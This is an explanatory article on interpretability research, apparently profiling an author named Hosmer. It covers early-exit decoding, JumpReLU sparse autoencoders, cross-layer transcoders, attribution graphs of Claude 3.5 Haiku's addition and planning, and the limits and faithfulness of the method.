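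In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce computation by running fewer layers. They converted the vector after each layer of a Llama model into a predicted token to see when the model reached its final prediction. On one programming prompt, it needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers. For one token, the model predicted "range" as early as layer 7, changed its prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation, so they trained models to rely less on the later layers. During training, they skipped layers at random, the later ones more often, and rewarded correct predictions from earlier layers.

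Stopping early still makes the output much worse by itself. When a 7-billion-parameter model stopped after layer 8 on a news summarization task, its score fell from 0.079 to 0.012. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore used the early layers only to draft several tokens, and had the remaining layers check them together. Checking is faster than writing, and mm makes the reason easy to picture. When a model generates one token at a time, a single row of numbers passes through a huge matrix of weights, whereas a draft of twelve tokens sends twelve rows through together. With the check, the score recovered to 0.078 and the model ran 1.86 times as fast as normal. The main drawback is that the model needs this special training first.

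## What part did Hosmer play in Anthropic's circuit tracing?

Hosmer is an author of both of Anthropic's March 2025 papers on circuit tracing, but not a core contributor to either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method from *Circuit Tracing* to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hosmer is listed tenth on both papers, but the exact position means little because it falls within a group of six names in alphabetical order. The group comes straight after most of the core contributors, so its members may have done more than those listed later.

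Both papers have contribution statements that sort the work into areas such as methodology, infrastructure and case studies, and readers can check these for Hosmer's exact tasks. Hosmer has a narrower credit in Anthropic's January 2025 update, for a note about training the networks that find features. Other people wrote the opening posts of Anthropic's May and June 2026 updates, but that is hardly evidence that Hosmer has left the company. Hosmer doesn't appear to have given any talks or interviews about AI risk or Anthropic's interpretability work, and the opinions in these jointly written papers aren't necessarily Hosmer's.

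### The January 2025 training recipe

The note covers sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the model's activity using only a few active features at a time. A crosscoder does this for several layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had introduced crosscoders three months earlier in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), which Hosmer did not coauthor.

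In the team's recipe, a feature is active only if its input *x* exceeds a threshold *θ*, which the network learns:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.9 gives 0 and an input of 2.5 gives 2.5. This sudden jump complicates training because a tiny change in the threshold usually has no effect on the output. The derivative is then zero, which gives the training program no direction in which to move the threshold. The team therefore substituted an artificial slope whenever the input was close to the threshold.

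The recipe also penalizes every active feature. If *s* is the feature's strength (its activation times the length of the vector it writes), the penalty is proportional to tanh(4*s*), which rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. Its value is 0.38 at strength 0.1, 0.999 at strength 1, and almost exactly the same at strength 5. A penalty proportional to strength would be five times as large at strength 5 as at strength 1, which would push useful features to be weaker than they should be.

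Some features never become active, so they contribute nothing. The team added a very small penalty for inactivity, which they found extremely helpful. They also started training with about 10,000 features active on each input and raised the main penalty gradually from zero.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in the March papers uses the same threshold function and tanh penalty. The note therefore connects Hosmer with a specific part of the method, although it doesn't divide the credit among its six authors. That part may not have been decisive, since Ameisen and colleagues found this combination only modestly better than the alternatives and suspected that other combinations would do about as well.

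### The cross-layer transcoder

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point. To follow a computation, researchers also need to know how one state leads to the next. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, again using only a few active features. In a CLT, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones:

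$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The prediction for layer 3 adds up contributions from features at layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimises the prediction error plus the sparsity penalty:

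$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c \, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

A larger λ gives fewer active features but worse predictions.

Letting features write to many layers makes the results easier to read, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. A CLT can represent this with one feature, while separate transcoders need a new one for each layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

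The team trained CLTs of several sizes on Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Prediction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | 3 billion | 16 billion |

Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the smaller model's but nearly twice the error, presumably because Haiku's internal computation is much more complex.

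### Splitting a CLT among processors

To train CLTs, the team divided the features among many accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Each accelerator computed what its features contributed to the predictions. An operation called an all-reduce then added up these partial predictions and sent every accelerator the total. Suppose the target for one number is 8, and the features on two accelerators contribute 3 and 4. After the all-reduce, both accelerators have the total, 7, so each can calculate that the prediction is 1 too low and adjust its own weights.

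The prediction is a matrix product, which Hosmer's mm tool can picture as a block. The inner dimension *k* indexes the features, each accelerator computes some of the block's layers, and the all-reduce adds the layers together.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate that a CLT multiplies each accelerator's network traffic by the number of layers, compared with separate transcoders, because its features contribute to the outputs of many layers. The arithmetic per accelerator stays the same, because each one devotes the same share of its memory to weights. The whole CLT is also larger, since with 17 layers it needs 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for separate transcoders.

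The team suggest cutting the decoder's block in the other direction, which they hadn't tried. Each accelerator would compute one slice of the output using all the features, so the accelerators would need to exchange only the active features, a few hundred per token, instead of full partial predictions for every layer.

The computing time outside groups would need to train a CLT depends heavily on the model. The team estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Hosmer may have worked on this engineering, which would suit their PyTorch experience, but that is only a guess.

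### From a prompt to a graph

The team built what they call a replacement model by replacing a model's MLP layers with the CLT's predictions. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the team kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

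This isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, partly because errors in early layers grow in later ones. The team therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They copy the attention weights and the factors that rescale vectors from the original model's run, and at each layer they add back the CLT's error, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that both reach the answer in the same way.

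The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error corrections and the possible outputs. With attention fixed, the strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The input to *t* is the sum of all the arrows that lead to it.

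One of Haiku's features is active when the first number in an addition prompt ends in 6 and the second in 9, as in "calc: 36+59=". Suppose its threshold is 2, and it receives 1.2 from features for the final 6 and 1.5 from features for the final 9. The total of 2.7 activates it, but neither contribution would alone.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the arrows and rescales them so that those leading to each node add up to 1. If *M* is the matrix of rescaled strengths, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

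$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. *M* covers direct connections, *M*² covers paths with two steps, and so on. For example, if a feature for sums ending in 95 supplied half the input to the output "95", and the 6 + 9 feature supplied 0.4 of that feature's input, the path between them would contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

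### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for Haiku shows several calculations running in parallel, whereas someone adding these numbers on paper would work out that 6 + 9 is 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. In one path, features for the final digits, 6 and 9, activate the 6 + 9 feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths use features for numbers such as "about 30" to estimate the size of the answer, and promote sums near 92. Together, the paths lead to 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

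The 6 + 9 feature is necessary because the model can't recognise all sums ending in 5 in a single step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If *h* is that input, then

$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = h(6,8) + h(7,9)$$

A feature for sums ending in 5 should be active for both pairs on the left, so its input must exceed its threshold for each of them. Its input must then also exceed the threshold for at least one pair on the right, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 14 or 16. The model therefore needs separate features for pairs such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, and combines them afterwards.

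To test this account, the team reversed the sign of groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the whole final-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. That interpretation is uncertain, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

Addition is unusually easy to study because the team could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These plots look a little like mm's pictures, except that every point has a known meaning. Before making them, the researchers had labelled features by reading texts that activated them, and had mistaken the 6 + 9 feature for a general ends-in-5 feature. Similar mistakes are probably more common with features for vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, where no complete plot is possible.

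### Other findings in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku reuses some of its addition features in very different contexts that also require adding. They also traced how it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

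When Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it started the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features could make it write a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence of planning in that poem, but the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

These are selected successes. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They therefore caution that failing to find dangerous reasoning with this method would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

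### What the graphs leave out

The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It copies the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. This isn't much of a problem for the addition prompt, but it hides the most important step in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces Haiku's answer of "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that come after "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three other features that seem to mark the correct option. They also found that holding the attention weights constant keeps the answer the same, so the choice must depend on attention.

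Another gap is that the graph can't show where error corrections come from. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity sometimes explains an answer. For example, Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress its features for being unable to answer.

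Features can also be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. Larger CLTs reduce another problem, but their features were even narrower.

### Does the CLT compute answers the way the model does?

A CLT could predict every MLP output correctly but compute it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues give a likely example, using a prompt whose answer is Denmark. With separate transcoders, the prompt produces a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another. The CLT's graph collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer and doesn't show this interaction. If the original model uses such a chain, the CLT's graph is wrong about the mechanism.

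The loss function gives the CLT a reason to take shortcuts like this. Suppose the model computes one thing at layer 1 and then uses it to compute another at layer 2. A faithful CLT would have a feature for each step. But if the second result always follows from the first, a single feature at layer 1 can write both outputs. If each output has strength 1 and *c* is 4, as in the January note, the penalties before multiplying by λ are

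$$2\tanh(4) \approx 2.00 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tanh(4\sqrt{2}) \approx 1.00$$

The shortcut incurs half the penalty and predicts the outputs equally well. Requiring a match at every MLP layer, not just in the final answer, rules out some unfaithful solutions but not this one. The incentive to take the shortcut is weaker where a later step combines several earlier results. For example, the answer 95 depends on both the final digit and the approximate size, so no single earlier feature could produce it.

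The team's experiments suggest that the graphs are useful but imperfect guides. Across 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Some agreement is almost automatic, because suppressing a feature nearly always reduces the features it feeds directly. Predicting effects over several steps is a stronger test, and the method does worse on it. When the team disturbed the original and corrected models in the same way, the changes were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably after that.

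Features in separate transcoders can't write to later layers, so they can't take the same shortcut. In these tests, the direction of the separate transcoders' changes matched the original model about as well as the CLT's did. The shortcuts therefore don't seem to have made CLTs much less faithful on average, though they could still make individual graphs misleading.

Other groups have since adopted the method. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes training CLTs and making attribution graphs largely by the same procedure. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, several organisations have replicated the approach, and there is now a public interface for making graphs. A free library also traces circuits in open models such as Gemma 2. These tools make it easier for outsiders to check particular graphs, but training CLTs with the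 same loss will still reward shortcuts.
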